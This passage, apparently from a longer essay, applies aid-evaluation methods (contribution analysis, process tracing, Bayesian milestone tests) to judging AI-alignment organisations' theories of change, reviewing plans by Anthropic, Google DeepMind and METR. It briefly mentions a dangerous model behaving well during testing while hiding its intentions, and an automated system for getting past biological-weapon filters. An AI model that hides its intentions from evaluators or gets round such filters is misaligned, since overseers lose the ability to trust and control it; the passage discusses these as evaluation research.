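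In 2018, just over half of the households assigned to receive an offer remembered getting one, and those most likely to migrate without help were also the most likely to remember. From this, Mitchell and colleagues estimated that officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching people who would have travelled anyway as into reaching people who needed the loan. The evidence is indirect because it relies on people's memories, and the researchers could not match their survey to the lender's records. It also doesn't explain why the loans had no effect in neighbouring districts where families looked much the same.

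The lender's records showed no problem in 2018. About 41 per cent of eligible households took a loan and migrated, the same share as in 2008. Only the comparison group revealed the problem, as with the nutrition project in Bangladesh.

### Deciding what to do before the results arrive

Karen Levy, who worked on No Lean Season at Evidence Action, later described a "pre-policy plan" in an interview with 80,000 Hours as a way to fill the gap in the programme's planning. Under such a plan, the people who will have to act on a study agree what they will do in each case before anyone has seen the results.

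Levy's example is No Sugar, a programme in Botswana that warned schoolgirls about the risk of HIV from older men. In an earlier study in Kenya, girls who heard similar information were 28 per cent less likely to become pregnant. Young 1ove, the organisation behind No Sugar, ran a new trial and worked out with government officials beforehand how they would respond to good and bad results. The results were disappointing. Levy recalls that everyone's first reaction was to go ahead anyway, and that the plan helped persuade them not to.

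This account comes from someone who took part, so it can't show that the programme would have continued without the plan. But it shows how strong the temptation was, even among people who had chosen to run the trial. Levy also points out that a plan can settle difficult questions early, such as how large an effect would be enough.

Evidence Action has published its reasons for leaving four programmes in Evidence Action's *Exited Programs*:

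| Programme | What the evidence showed | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| No Lean Season | No significant effect in the 2017 trial | The trial, the loss of the partner and better uses for the effort |
| No Sugar | No clear benefit | The trial |
| Nutrition advice for mothers in Kenya | Inconclusive, because of contamination in the trial | No clear case for continuing |
| Volunteer tutoring in Kenya | Volunteers reported that 65 per cent of pupils moved up at least one reading level | Lack of money and a change of strategy |

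Even at a charity known for following the evidence, only one of the four closures was mainly due to a trial result. The tutoring programme ended even though the available figures looked good, though these had no comparison group. GiveWell's record is similar. No Lean Season was the second top charity it had removed since 2011. It had removed the first, the Against Malaria Foundation, because of doubts about how quickly the foundation could use more money.

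### The Millennium Villages

The Millennium Villages Project, by contrast, started without a comparison group. The economist Jeffrey Sachs and his colleagues launched it in the mid-2000s to show that rural African communities could escape extreme poverty if they received help with farming, health, schools and infrastructure all at once.

Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes tried to fill this gap in *When does rigorous impact evaluation make a difference?* (2011). The project had reported large improvements by comparing its villages before and after. Clemens and Demombynes compared the sites in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria with trends in the surrounding areas and found much more modest effects, because life was improving outside the project too. They did not consider their own comparison rigorous either. The project had chosen its sites subjectively and had no baseline data for comparison villages,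 so nobody could run a rigorous test afterwards.

The project's team responded with its own comparisons, claiming in a 2012 paper in *The Lancet* that child deaths were falling three times as fast in the project villages as in the countries around them. Critics including Clemens and Demombynes showed that the national figure was wrong, and the team withdrew the claim.

The final evaluation, by Shira Mitchell, Andrew Gelman and colleagues (2018), compared ten project sites with villages that the evaluators had matched to them afterwards. The project villages did significantly better on 30 of 40 outcomes, with the clearest gains in farming and health. The evaluators found no significant effect on poverty as measured by household consumption, and the sites met only a third of the project's targets. The project had already ended in 2015, the deadline for the United Nations goals it was built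 around.

### Do officials act on evidence?

Studies of many decisions give a better idea of what is normal than a few famous cases do. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run to improve their letters and messages to residents. The cities later adopted a tested version in only 27 per cent of cases. Adoption depended little on the strength of the evidence and most on whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted changes to existing messages 67 per cent of the time and new messages 12 per cent of the time.

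*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, found more interest in evidence among Brazilian mayors. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and they changed their beliefs in response. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. That is a sizeable effect for a short briefing, but the policy was cheap and easy to introduce, and no one had to give anything up.

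Both studies are about adopting something that works. Stopping something that doesn't is probably harder, because staff, partners and recipients want it to continue. The study closest to this problem is Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville's *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023). They asked policymakers and development staff how well they expected a programme to work, showed them results and then asked again. Participants changed their minds more when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. An official who reacts like this to a mix of good and bad studies will end up too optimistic, even without ignoring the evidence altogether.

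### Programmes that end for other reasons

Far more programmes have ended recently because of politics than because of evaluations. In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid. In March, after a review of about six weeks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes at its aid agency, USAID. The review's stated test was whether programmes served American national interests. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence.

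Cuts this large end both effective and ineffective programmes. An outsider who sees a programme close therefore needs to find out what its managers knew at the time, and whether they would have kept it open if the results had been good.

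## Which of these tests still work when the final outcome cannot be observed?

The researchers who tested No Lean Season could count the outcome and compare villages. An evaluator of alignment work can't count the result that matters most, and has no comparison group for it. But they can still test much of the plan, using methods that development evaluators apply to advocacy campaigns, government reforms and other programmes that don't suit a trial.

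### What an evaluator of alignment work lacks

Many aid programmes, like alignment work, have no comparison group. Gugerty and Karlan (2018), in *Ten Reasons Not to Measure Impact*, point out that nobody can sensibly randomise trade policy across countries, and that advocacy campaigns often target whole countries or provinces. Karlan founded Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit that has run more than 650 randomised trials but can't use one to measure its own impact. It estimated that the successes that grew out of its research were worth 74 times its total spending. If it deserved only 10 per cent of the credit, the figure would still be 7.4 times, but nobody knows what share it deserves.

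Outsiders also lack repeated trials. A bed-net charity works with thousands of households, while an AI developer may decide only a few times whether to hold back a dangerous model. People campaigning to change one law have a similar problem, because there is one parliament and perhaps one vote.

The outcome may also arrive too late to be useful. *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (Stern et al., DFID, 2012) notes that reforming a school system takes longer than handing out mosquito nets. Some programmes make things worse before they make them better, and others seem to do nothing for years before a sudden improvement, so an evaluator who measures at the wrong time can misjudge them. In alignment, the most important evidence may come too late to choose a different plan.

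Much of the data is private because developers own the models, the internal test results and the records of their own decisions. Aid evaluators more often lack data because of danger or disorder, as they did in north-east Afghanistan.

Finally, the environment is unstable, so a tool that works on the model researchers studied may fail on the one that replaces it. Conditions in disaster relief change just as fast, and Gugerty and Karlan say many relief programmes would be difficult or impossible to evaluate for impact.

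Alignment is less unusual than it first appears. DFID found that experiments and statistical methods suited only a small proportion of its programmes. The clearest difference is that campaigners eventually learn whether parliament passed the law, while an alignment organisation may never learn whether there was a catastrophe to prevent.

The DFID team compared what different methods require. Statistical methods need many varied cases, and experiments need cases that are nearly identical except for the programme. An evaluator who traces how one event led to another can work with a single case if they have good access to several sources of data, but they can say little about how large the effect was.

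### Asking whether the work made a difference

The DFID team suggested asking whether a programme made a difference, instead of how much of the result it caused. It concluded that most aid programmes are contributory causes, which produce a result only in combination with other things. Smoking is a contributory cause of lung cancer, although many smokers never get the disease and some people who get it never smoked. A programme is a contributory cause if it and the conditions around it were together enough to produce the result, but those conditions alone would not have been.

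The team's example is a nonprofit that pays for campaigns to change government budgets. The evaluator asks whether the campaign and the other pressures on the government together explain the change, and whether the other pressures would have been enough alone. To answer this, they check that each step from the campaign to the budget happened, and consider rival explanations for each one. They don't try to calculate the campaign's share of the new spending.

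Contribution analysis turns this reasoning into a procedure. John Mayne, who had worked at Canada's national audit office, described it in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief from a programme that supports agricultural research. An evaluator can reasonably conclude that a programme contributed to a result if:

- the theory of change is plausible, and at least some of the key people involved accept it
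- staff carried out the planned activities
- the expected chain of results occurred
- the evaluator has examined other influences, and has either ruled them out or given them their share of the credit.

The evaluator first decides what causal question to ask and how much confidence the answer needs. They write out the theory, with the assumptions and risks for each link, and gather the existing evidence. They use this to draft an account of what the programme contributed. They then identify the weakest parts of that account, collect new evidence on them and revise it, several times if necessary.

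Mayne's example is a project that trained agricultural research organisations in planning and evaluation. The project team expected them to try the new methods, adopt them permanently, manage their research better and eventually run better agricultural programmes. One risk to the first link in this chain was that organisations would adopt the methods only partially, to show donors they were interested. An AI developer could adopt a safety tool for a similar reason, so an outsider should ask whether the tool has ever changed a decision.

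Mayne also separates the results an organisation controls from those it influences directly and those it influences only indirectly. An interpretability team controls whether it publishes a tool, can directly influence whether developers use it, and can only indirectly influence what they do when it shows that a model is dangerous. Because there is so little research on the later links, an evaluator might establish fairly firmly that developers adopted a tool because of the team's work, but could judge only tentatively whether this made AI safer.

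Contribution analysis is poor at measuring how large a contribution was. Ton, Mayne and colleagues accept that a numerical estimate may be impossible, though they suggest ways to rank contributions or measure them roughly. Evaluators can also do this kind of work badly. The DFID team studied ten evaluations that went beyond experiments and statistics, and found that nearly all were weak at showing cause and effect and that some emphasised successes over failures. Evaluators can easily fit an account of a contribution to whatever happened, producing the kind of compelling story that Connell and Kubisch warned about.

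### Looking for the traces a cause would leave

Process tracing gives evaluators a stricter way to test such accounts. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, compares it to detective work. The evaluator lists the possible explanations for a result, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for that evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

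Suppose an interpretability team says that a developer held back a model because the team's tool exposed a danger. These are invented examples of evidence for each test:

| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The developer's staff had attended the team's talks | Slightly more believable | Slightly less believable |
| Hoop | The developer ran the tool before it decided | Still possible, but not confirmed | Ruled out |
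| Smoking gun | A memo from the time gives the tool's finding as the reason | Confirmed | Somewhat less believable |
| Doubly decisive | A complete record of the decision shows whether the finding changed it | Confirmed, and rival explanations ruled out | Ruled out |

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing doesn't confirm it. If the developer ran the tool only after delaying the model, the tool cannot have caused the delay. If it ran the tool beforehand, the delay could still have had another cause. The memo would be a smoking gun, which is strong evidence for an explanation, but its absence would mean little because people don't write down all their reasons. Collier warns against applying these categories too rigidly and says that social scientists can rarely rule out an explanation for certain.

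The evaluator has to test the rival explanations as hard as the team's claim. Perhaps ordinary tests had found the same danger, a regulator had objected, or the product was not ready. Bennett points out that evidence consistent with an explanation can still make it less likely if it fits a rival better. A memo with no more detail than "safety concerns" would fit the team's claim, but it might fit the ordinary-tests explanation better.

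Missing evidence is especially hard for an outsider to interpret. According to *Qualitative Methods*, evaluators who don't find what they expected should ask whether they had full access to the record and whether their sources were hiding something. Someone who has read only a company's blog posts can't conclude much from not finding a memo.

Evaluators have used process tracing mostly on work that resembles the middle of an alignment organisation's chain, where it has to influence people it doesn't control. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) discusses its use on Oxfam's campaign for universal health care in Ghana and on an index meant to change hunger policy in Tanzania. All six evaluations in *Process Tracing as a Practical Evaluation Method* examine efforts to influence others, often people in power. *Process Tracing* covers an evaluation of the World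 Bank's knowledge and policy work in a middle-income country. That work is even closer to a research organisation's attempts to change what governments and companies do. Process tracing can't estimate a programme's net effect (IIED, *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*).

### How much should a milestone change an outsider's mind?

Programme evaluators have an advantage over most social scientists, who have to devise their tests after the events they study. Bennett notes that the people who design a programme can say in advance what evidence would show that it is working. Reaching a milestone can be such evidence, but it is weaker evidence the more likely the organisation was to reach it even if its theory was wrong.

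Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Let *p* be the outsider's belief in the theory beforehand, *a* the chance of passing the milestone if the theory is true, and *b* the chance of passing if it is false. After a pass, the outsider's belief should be

*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

After a failure, the same formula applies with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* in place of *a* and *b*.

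Suppose the outsider gives a 30 per cent chance to the theory that a team's tool can expose dangers that ordinary tests miss. The team promises to get the tool running on a larger model by June. The outsider thinks the team has a 90 per cent chance of doing this if the theory is true, and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, because good engineers can get a tool running even if it finds nothing useful.

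If 30 out of 100 theories like this one are true, 27 of the true ones would pass, and so would 42 of the 70 false ones. Only 27 of the 69 passes would come from true theories, so a pass should raise the outsider's belief from 30 to about 39 per cent.

A harder milestone would be for the team to find flaws that another group had hidden in a model and that ordinary tests had missed. A team might pass 90 per cent of the time if its theory is true but only 10 per cent if it is false. If 30 of 100 teams had true theories, 27 of those teams would pass, along with 7 whose theories were false. A pass would therefore raise the probability that a team's theory is true from 30 per cent to about 79 per cent.

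The last row of this table adds a result that would be impressive but that even a true theory would not usually produce:

| Milestone | Passes if true | Passes if false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool runs on a larger model | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Tool finds hidden flaws that ordinary tests missed | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Tool finds a serious, unknown flaw in a released model | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |

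The easy milestone works like a hoop test. A team with a true theory should nearly always reach it, so failing cuts belief in the theory by two thirds, while passing adds little. The unknown flaw works like a smoking-gun test, because finding one would be very strong evidence for the theory, while not finding one would be only modest evidence against it.

Several easy milestones can add up. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being passed when the theory is right and a 60 per cent chance when it is wrong, five independent passes would raise belief in the theory from 30 to about 76 per cent, still slightly less than one pass of the harder test. But real milestones are rarely independent, because the same skilled engineers could get the tool running on all five models. Bennett makes a similar point about evidence in general, that each new piece of the same kind adds less.

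People will disagree about the numbers. If a sceptic gives the theory a 10 per cent chance of being true and an optimist gives it 50, a pass on the hidden-flaws test should raise their estimates to 50 and 90 per cent. A failure should lower them to about 1 and 10 per cent, so both should then think the theory is probably wrong. People will probably disagree most about the chance of passing the test if the theory is false. Bennett suggests asking several people for such estimates, and reserving formal calculations for the few most important pieces of evidence. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* (2023) argues for a "middle path" in which evaluators structure their judgements with evidence tests and scoring guides.

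The calculation also applies only to the claim the milestone tests. For example, a team that finds hidden flaws has not shown that developers will act on its findings. The DFID team describes a similar puzzle in aid, where most projects succeed but the larger programmes they belong to often fail.

Once staff know which measure counts, they may aim for the measure instead of the goal. Bennett would like measures that staff can meet only by carrying out the plan. But if the measures are too detailed, someone who finds a better approach has to choose between meeting them and following their own judgement.

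### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Some alignment researchers object more fundamentally that it is nearly impossible to name a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, nor Darwin how the theory of evolution would, least of all before they had developed those ideas. If donors insist on seeing each step from research to outcome, researchers may choose modest projects that are easy to explain and give up on understanding intelligence itself.

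This objection is partly right, because an evaluator can't write a test for a discovery nobody has imagined. But Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about how often curiosity leads to a discovery, since we don't remember the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Some researchers reply that curiosity drove much of the progress that made AI risky, so good intentions and an interesting question are not enough. Others think small, practical improvements can reduce the risk substantially without any breakthrough.

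An outsider can check whether researchers set a time limit on exploratory work and what they did when it expired. A time limit lets researchers explore without predicting what they will find. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which has changed its own plans, recommends exploring freely for a fixed period and then trying to show that the resulting insight helps with a concrete task, which researchers may choose afterwards. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising, but it allows longer where experiments are slow, and two weeks would be far too short for some questions. It recommends at most one extension for work that still has no such task. Its members accept that this approach may miss some breakthroughs, and they disagree about how much undirected research the field needs.

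Researchers can also write the theory after the discovery and test it from then on. Bennett argues that a theory developed from a case can be tested on the same case, contrary to a common claim, as long as the test uses new evidence. If an unexpected result suggests a rare illness, a doctor runs another test on the same patient. Similarly, a team that stumbles on a way to read a model's goals can state what should follow if the method works, then check for it.

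Gugerty and Karlan argue instead that some organisations should monitor their work well and not try to measure impact. They give ten reasons, including an unfinished theory, a chaotic setting, a programme too small to produce a clear result, and policies that cover a whole country. They consider an impact evaluation with an ambiguous result worse than none, because it uses money that could have helped people.

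Gugerty and Karlan still want organisations to have a clear theory of change and to track whether its early steps are happening. Besides spending and activities, they recommend recording who takes part, how participants use what the organisation offers, and what participants think of it. An interpretability team could record which developers try its tool, whether they still use it six months later, and why some stop. Gugerty and Karlan advise collecting information only if the organisation would act on it.

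Charity Intelligence's *Zero Reasons Not to Measure Impact* objects that Gugerty and Karlan's title is misleading, because they are really arguing against strict controlled trials. Much of this disagreement is about the word "impact". Gugerty and Karlan use it only for the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. By that definition, an alignment organisation usually can't measure its final impact, and it would do better to admit this than to publish an invented number of disasters prevented.

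Monitoring is less reassuring in alignment than in some aid programmes. When Zambia's education ministry expanded a teaching method that had already worked elsewhere, officials could concentrate on whether schools used it properly. Equally good monitoring of an alignment team's tool will show whether developers use it, but not whether using it makes a catastrophe less likely.

The objection therefore justifies asking less of exploratory research, which may have only a review date and a reason to look in a particular place. It is a much weaker defence for an organisation that raises money by claiming its work will make AI safer, because outsiders can reasonably expect an organisation that makes this claim to explain how.

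### Seven things to look for

An outsider who wants to use these methods should look for seven features in what an organisation publishes:

| Feature | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Written causal links | An evaluator can't look for the traces of a step that nobody has described. |
| Stated assumptions | If developers ignore a good tool, outsiders need to know whether the plan depended on their using it. They can also watch for an assumption failing before the results arrive. |
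| Dated milestones with a test | A date prevents endless postponement. A clear test lets outsiders judge how easily the organisation could have passed with a false theory. |
| A named grader | People who wrote a plan have a reason to count a near miss as a success. Readers need to know who made the decision and what they stood to gain. |
| Exit criteria | Evidence Action agreed to a large trial but not to what it would do if the trial failed. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. |
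| A public record of changes | Good organisations revise their plans. Dated versions show whether they changed a target before or after they knew the result. |
| Access to the evidence | A missing trace counts against a claim only if the evaluator could have found it. Without access, outsiders are relying on the organisation's own account. |

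## What do alignment organisations publish about how their work is meant to help?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, have explained at length how they hope to make AI safe. They describe their assumptions in more detail than what they will achieve and by when. Outsiders have also written theories of change for dozens of research programmes, often without the researchers' help.

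### Four plans and seven features

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the company's strategy. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) lists what Anthropic, or a company like it, would need to do as AI approaches and passes human ability. Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic, but wrote that nothing in the piece was a firm commitment and that most colleagues would disagree with some of it.

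*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The newest of the four documents is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of goals that the company last updated on 19 October 2026.

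| Feature | Core Views (2023) | The Checklist (2024) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Roadmap (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written causal links | Partly. Says what research would contribute if alignment proves easy, hard or impossible | Yes. Research supplies evidence about a model's safety, which influences whether to release it | Yes. Explains how each safeguard should prevent harm | Partly. Gives each goal a purpose, but does not connect the goals to a final result |
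| Stated assumptions | Yes. Three scenarios and a forecast of AI progress | Yes. Seven, and one built into the structure | Yes. Five, with evidence for each | Partly. Says how soon AI might automate research |
| Dated milestones with a test | No. Promises some commitments "in the near future" | No. Ties goals to AI's abilities, not to dates | No. Describes areas of research | Partly. Dates for security, misuse and policy, but no dated alignment goal |
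| Named grader | No. Plans outside evaluation, but names no evaluator | No. Wants evidence that would convince third parties | No. Suggests separate teams to attack the safeguards | Yes. Anthropic grades itself |
| Exit criteria | Partly. Would argue for a halt if safety proved unsolvable, but sets no threshold | Partly. Relies on a separate policy for pausing | Partly. Would rethink the plan if a new way of building AI took over | No. Missing a goal does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything |
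| Public record of changes | No. Describes plans as short-term bets | No. Describes itself as a snapshot | No. Expects the approach to evolve | Yes. A dated log and an archive |
| Access to the evidence | Partly. Anthropic publishes safety research, but generally not research that makes AI more capable | Partly. Wants public evidence that Anthropic meets its standards | Partly. Cites published studies for its assumptions | Partly. Staff, the board and a company trust see a version without redactions |

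No document has all seven features. The three long ones explain why the work should help but set no deadlines. The roadmap sets deadlines but doesn't explain why meeting them would make AI safe. Outsiders can also follow changes to the roadmap, because Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has finished or substantially altered. In October 2026 Anthropic retired its alignment goal without setting a new one, though it still promises to keep up to date the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave.

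Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. But GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, describes the goals in Anthropic's roadmap as non-binding in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI is harder to place in the table. In 2022 its researchers published a plan to automate alignment research, and Shah and colleagues contrast that plan with their own. By late 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* listed OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None", but added that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, offered personal views. That entry covered only alignment research. OpenAI also had a Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for dangerous abilities.

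METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a shorter chain of steps. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that METR works out how AI could cause harm, designs tests for the abilities this would require, and recommends safeguards based on the results. She also wanted METR to tell people which dangers a test can rule out, and under what assumptions. At the time, METR mostly tested what models could do, but Barnes expected it might later need to test whether they were aligned or whether people could control them.

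METR's broader aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. Someone describing this plan in a later online discussion thought it had stayed much the same throughout METR's existence. But they were relying on memory, and suspected that they might once have put more weight on conditional promises by AI companies. A dated public record would show whether the plan had changed.

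### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues give the fullest account of their assumptions and explain how each one shaped the plan. The last column of this table adds what an outsider would have to see to conclude that each assumption was wrong.

| Assumption | What it means for the plan | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way | Safeguards can be designed for today's kind of AI | Progress slows to a crawl, or another method takes over |
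| AI will not stop improving at human level | People will need AI's help to supervise AI | Abilities stall at human level on many tasks for years |
| Nobody knows when AGI will arrive | Safeguards must be ready at short notice | Strong evidence for a particular date |
| AI might greatly speed up its own development | AI may have to do much of the safety research | Evidence that such a speed-up is implausible |
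| AI's abilities will not leap ahead without a matching increase in resources | Researchers can find mistakes while models are still fairly weak | A large leap in many abilities at once, without such an increase |

Shah and colleagues are unusually clear about what would prove the assumption about current methods false. They say the methods could "hit a wall" or researchers could abandon them for something better. If progress stopped, much of the safety research would become less relevant, but so would the danger. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach if a new method took over.

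They also give reasons to expect neither soon. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, and they cite a study that found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes between six and seven years. An outsider can compare these figures with estimates of the computing power used to train new models. A shortfall would weaken the case for continued progress but not refute it, because better algorithms could make up some of the difference.

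The assumption about dates is much harder to contradict, because the plan allows for AGI arriving in 2029 and also for it not having arrived by 2060. Surveys of AI researchers show why Shah and colleagues were reluctant to choose a date. In 2022, researchers gave an even chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later, the date had moved to 2047.

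A claim that fits any outcome can still be a good reason for a precaution. Someone who buys fire insurance isn't proved wrong when the house doesn't burn down. But events consistent with such a claim don't show that the organisation had foresight, so an outsider can only ask whether the precaution is worthwhile. Google DeepMind's paper concentrates on safeguards that developers could add to current systems. It leaves out research that is more basic and might take many years but bring greater benefits.

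### Turning "plausible" into a number

Shah and colleagues assume that AI might speed up its own development. They claim only that this is plausible, which sounds just as hard to refute, but they connect it to a quantity that economists have tried to measure.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort spent on improving it. In the model they use, the growth rate of *A* is

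θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Research effort is then proportional to the efficiency of the software, so *A* can replace *I* (apart from a constant) and the growth rate becomes proportional to

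*A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the data can't settle whether the ratio is above 1. The typical estimate for several other kinds of software was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model is also crude. It leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, which makes growth look too fast, and it assumes nobody buys more computers, which makes growth look too slow.

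Better data could make an outsider more or less confident in this assumption before any runaway growth began. If many careful studies put the ratio well below 1, a plan that depended on preparing for sudden acceleration would be less justified.

### What counts as a leap?

The plan depends most on the assumption that progress will be gradual, because gradual progress would let Google DeepMind learn from mistakes. If each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can discover that a safeguard is failing before the failure becomes disastrous.

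Shah and colleagues accept some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A surprise is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. They searched for cases where a model's score had jumped from the level of guessing to above 90 per cent, and found only a few. GPT-3 did this on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task chosen because language models did badly on it. In both cases the newer model had used roughly ten times as much computing power as the older one, or more. Overall scores across many tasks have been easier to predict. They cite a study that predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power.

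This assumption could clearly be wrong, but an outsider would have trouble proving it. Shah and colleagues don't say how many surprises are too many. They also define a leap relative to computing power, data and research effort, which companies often keep private. Even Shah and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the computing power behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because OpenAI had not published the figures.

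If AI starts doing the research, its work counts as research effort too. A model could then improve enormously in a month without contradicting the assumption, as long as AI had done a correspondingly large amount of research. To test the assumption, outsiders would therefore need to know how much research a company's AI was doing. The company could publish these figures or let an auditor see them.

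The paper also makes assumptions outside its formal list of five. Its plan against misuse depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in large models from a few developers, who can then restrict access to them. If criminals could get the same abilities by combining small components that anyone can build, restricting one component would not help. Shah and colleagues say this some pages before the list. An outsider should look for assumptions throughout a plan, including the parts about what it leaves out.

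Some later evidence bears on the assumption that AI won't stop at human level. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system for finding ways round the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The company compared the system with people who had competed for rewards on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks to months.

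Machines had already outperformed people at some tasks, including chess, so the result adds only a little support to the general claim. It is better evidence for Shah and colleagues' conclusion from that claim that AI will be able to take over parts of safety work. But finding a way past a filter is easier to assess than most safety work, because the attempt either works or doesn't.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

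Anthropic took a different approach in 2023. It did not commit itself to one view of how hard alignment would be, and described three possibilities:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. Anthropic would help spread the benefits of AI and deal with problems such as misuse.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference here.
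- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and try to persuade the world not to build one.

Staff disagreed about which scenario was most likely. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that some were very pessimistic and others optimistic, but that they broadly agreed on taking the whole range seriously. He thought that even a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying, and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very strong evidence against catastrophe.

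Stating what the organisation would do in each case is useful because outsiders can later compare its behaviour with the scenario it believes it is in. However, it is hard to tell which scenario is the actual one. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, since a dangerous model might behave well during testing.

Suppose an outsider considers the optimistic and the most pessimistic scenarios equally likely, and thinks today's models would have a 95 per cent chance of behaving well in the optimistic one and a 90 per cent chance in the pessimistic one. Seeing the models behave well should then raise the probability of the optimistic scenario from 50 to only about 51 per cent. A new test would help if its results were likely to differ between the two scenarios. If it had a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing suspicious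 in the optimistic scenario but only 30 per cent in the pessimistic one, a clean result would raise the probability of the optimistic scenario from 50 to 75 per cent.

Anthropic hoped that interpretability would provide a way to distinguish a trustworthy model from one that was hiding its intentions, and called it a "big, risky bet". By October 2026 the company was reporting that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses models. This shows that its staff use the tools, which is one step in the theory of change, but not that the tools could make that distinction.

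Evidence about how models behave has been fairly encouraging. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, despite some issues. But Hubinger still considered alignment hard and unsolved overall, and said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, said in the same article that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

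These observations count against the simpler pessimistic view that even moderately capable models should already be hard to steer, but they do little to distinguish the optimistic scenario from the one Anthropic was most worried about. Some critics say a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems is unfalsifiable in practice. That complaint is fair if the pessimist can't name any earlier sign of danger. But being hard to detect doesn't make a danger less likely, and a pessimist can answer the complaint by proposing a test that today's models might fail.

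*Core Views* is also vague about when Anthropic would change course. It says the company should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has "sufficient evidence" that it isn't, but doesn't say how much evidence would be sufficient. It leaves out some assumptions entirely. Andy Matuschak, in published notes on the document, objected that it never discusses the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and staff, all of whom would be under pressure to move faster. It also doesn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. A theory of change should cover both, because they affect steps that Anthropic can't control.

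### The assumptions in The Checklist

Bowman divides the future into three periods. In the first, companies prepare for AI that could replace people in any job that can be done remotely. In the second, such AI exists and does much of the safety research. In the third, AI is far more capable than people, and it may be too late to recover from major errors. Seven assumptions lie behind this, which Bowman considers plausible but not certain:

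1. AI as capable as people is possible.
2. AI can go well beyond human ability.
3. Human-level AI will probably arrive this decade, in a world not wildly different from today's.
4. It could then speed up AI research so much that far more capable systems follow within months or years.
5. Powerful AI could be extremely destructive if people release it carelessly.
6. Many such systems will be able to pursue large goals for long periods with little supervision.
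7. Alignment takes real effort, and gets harder as AI becomes more powerful.

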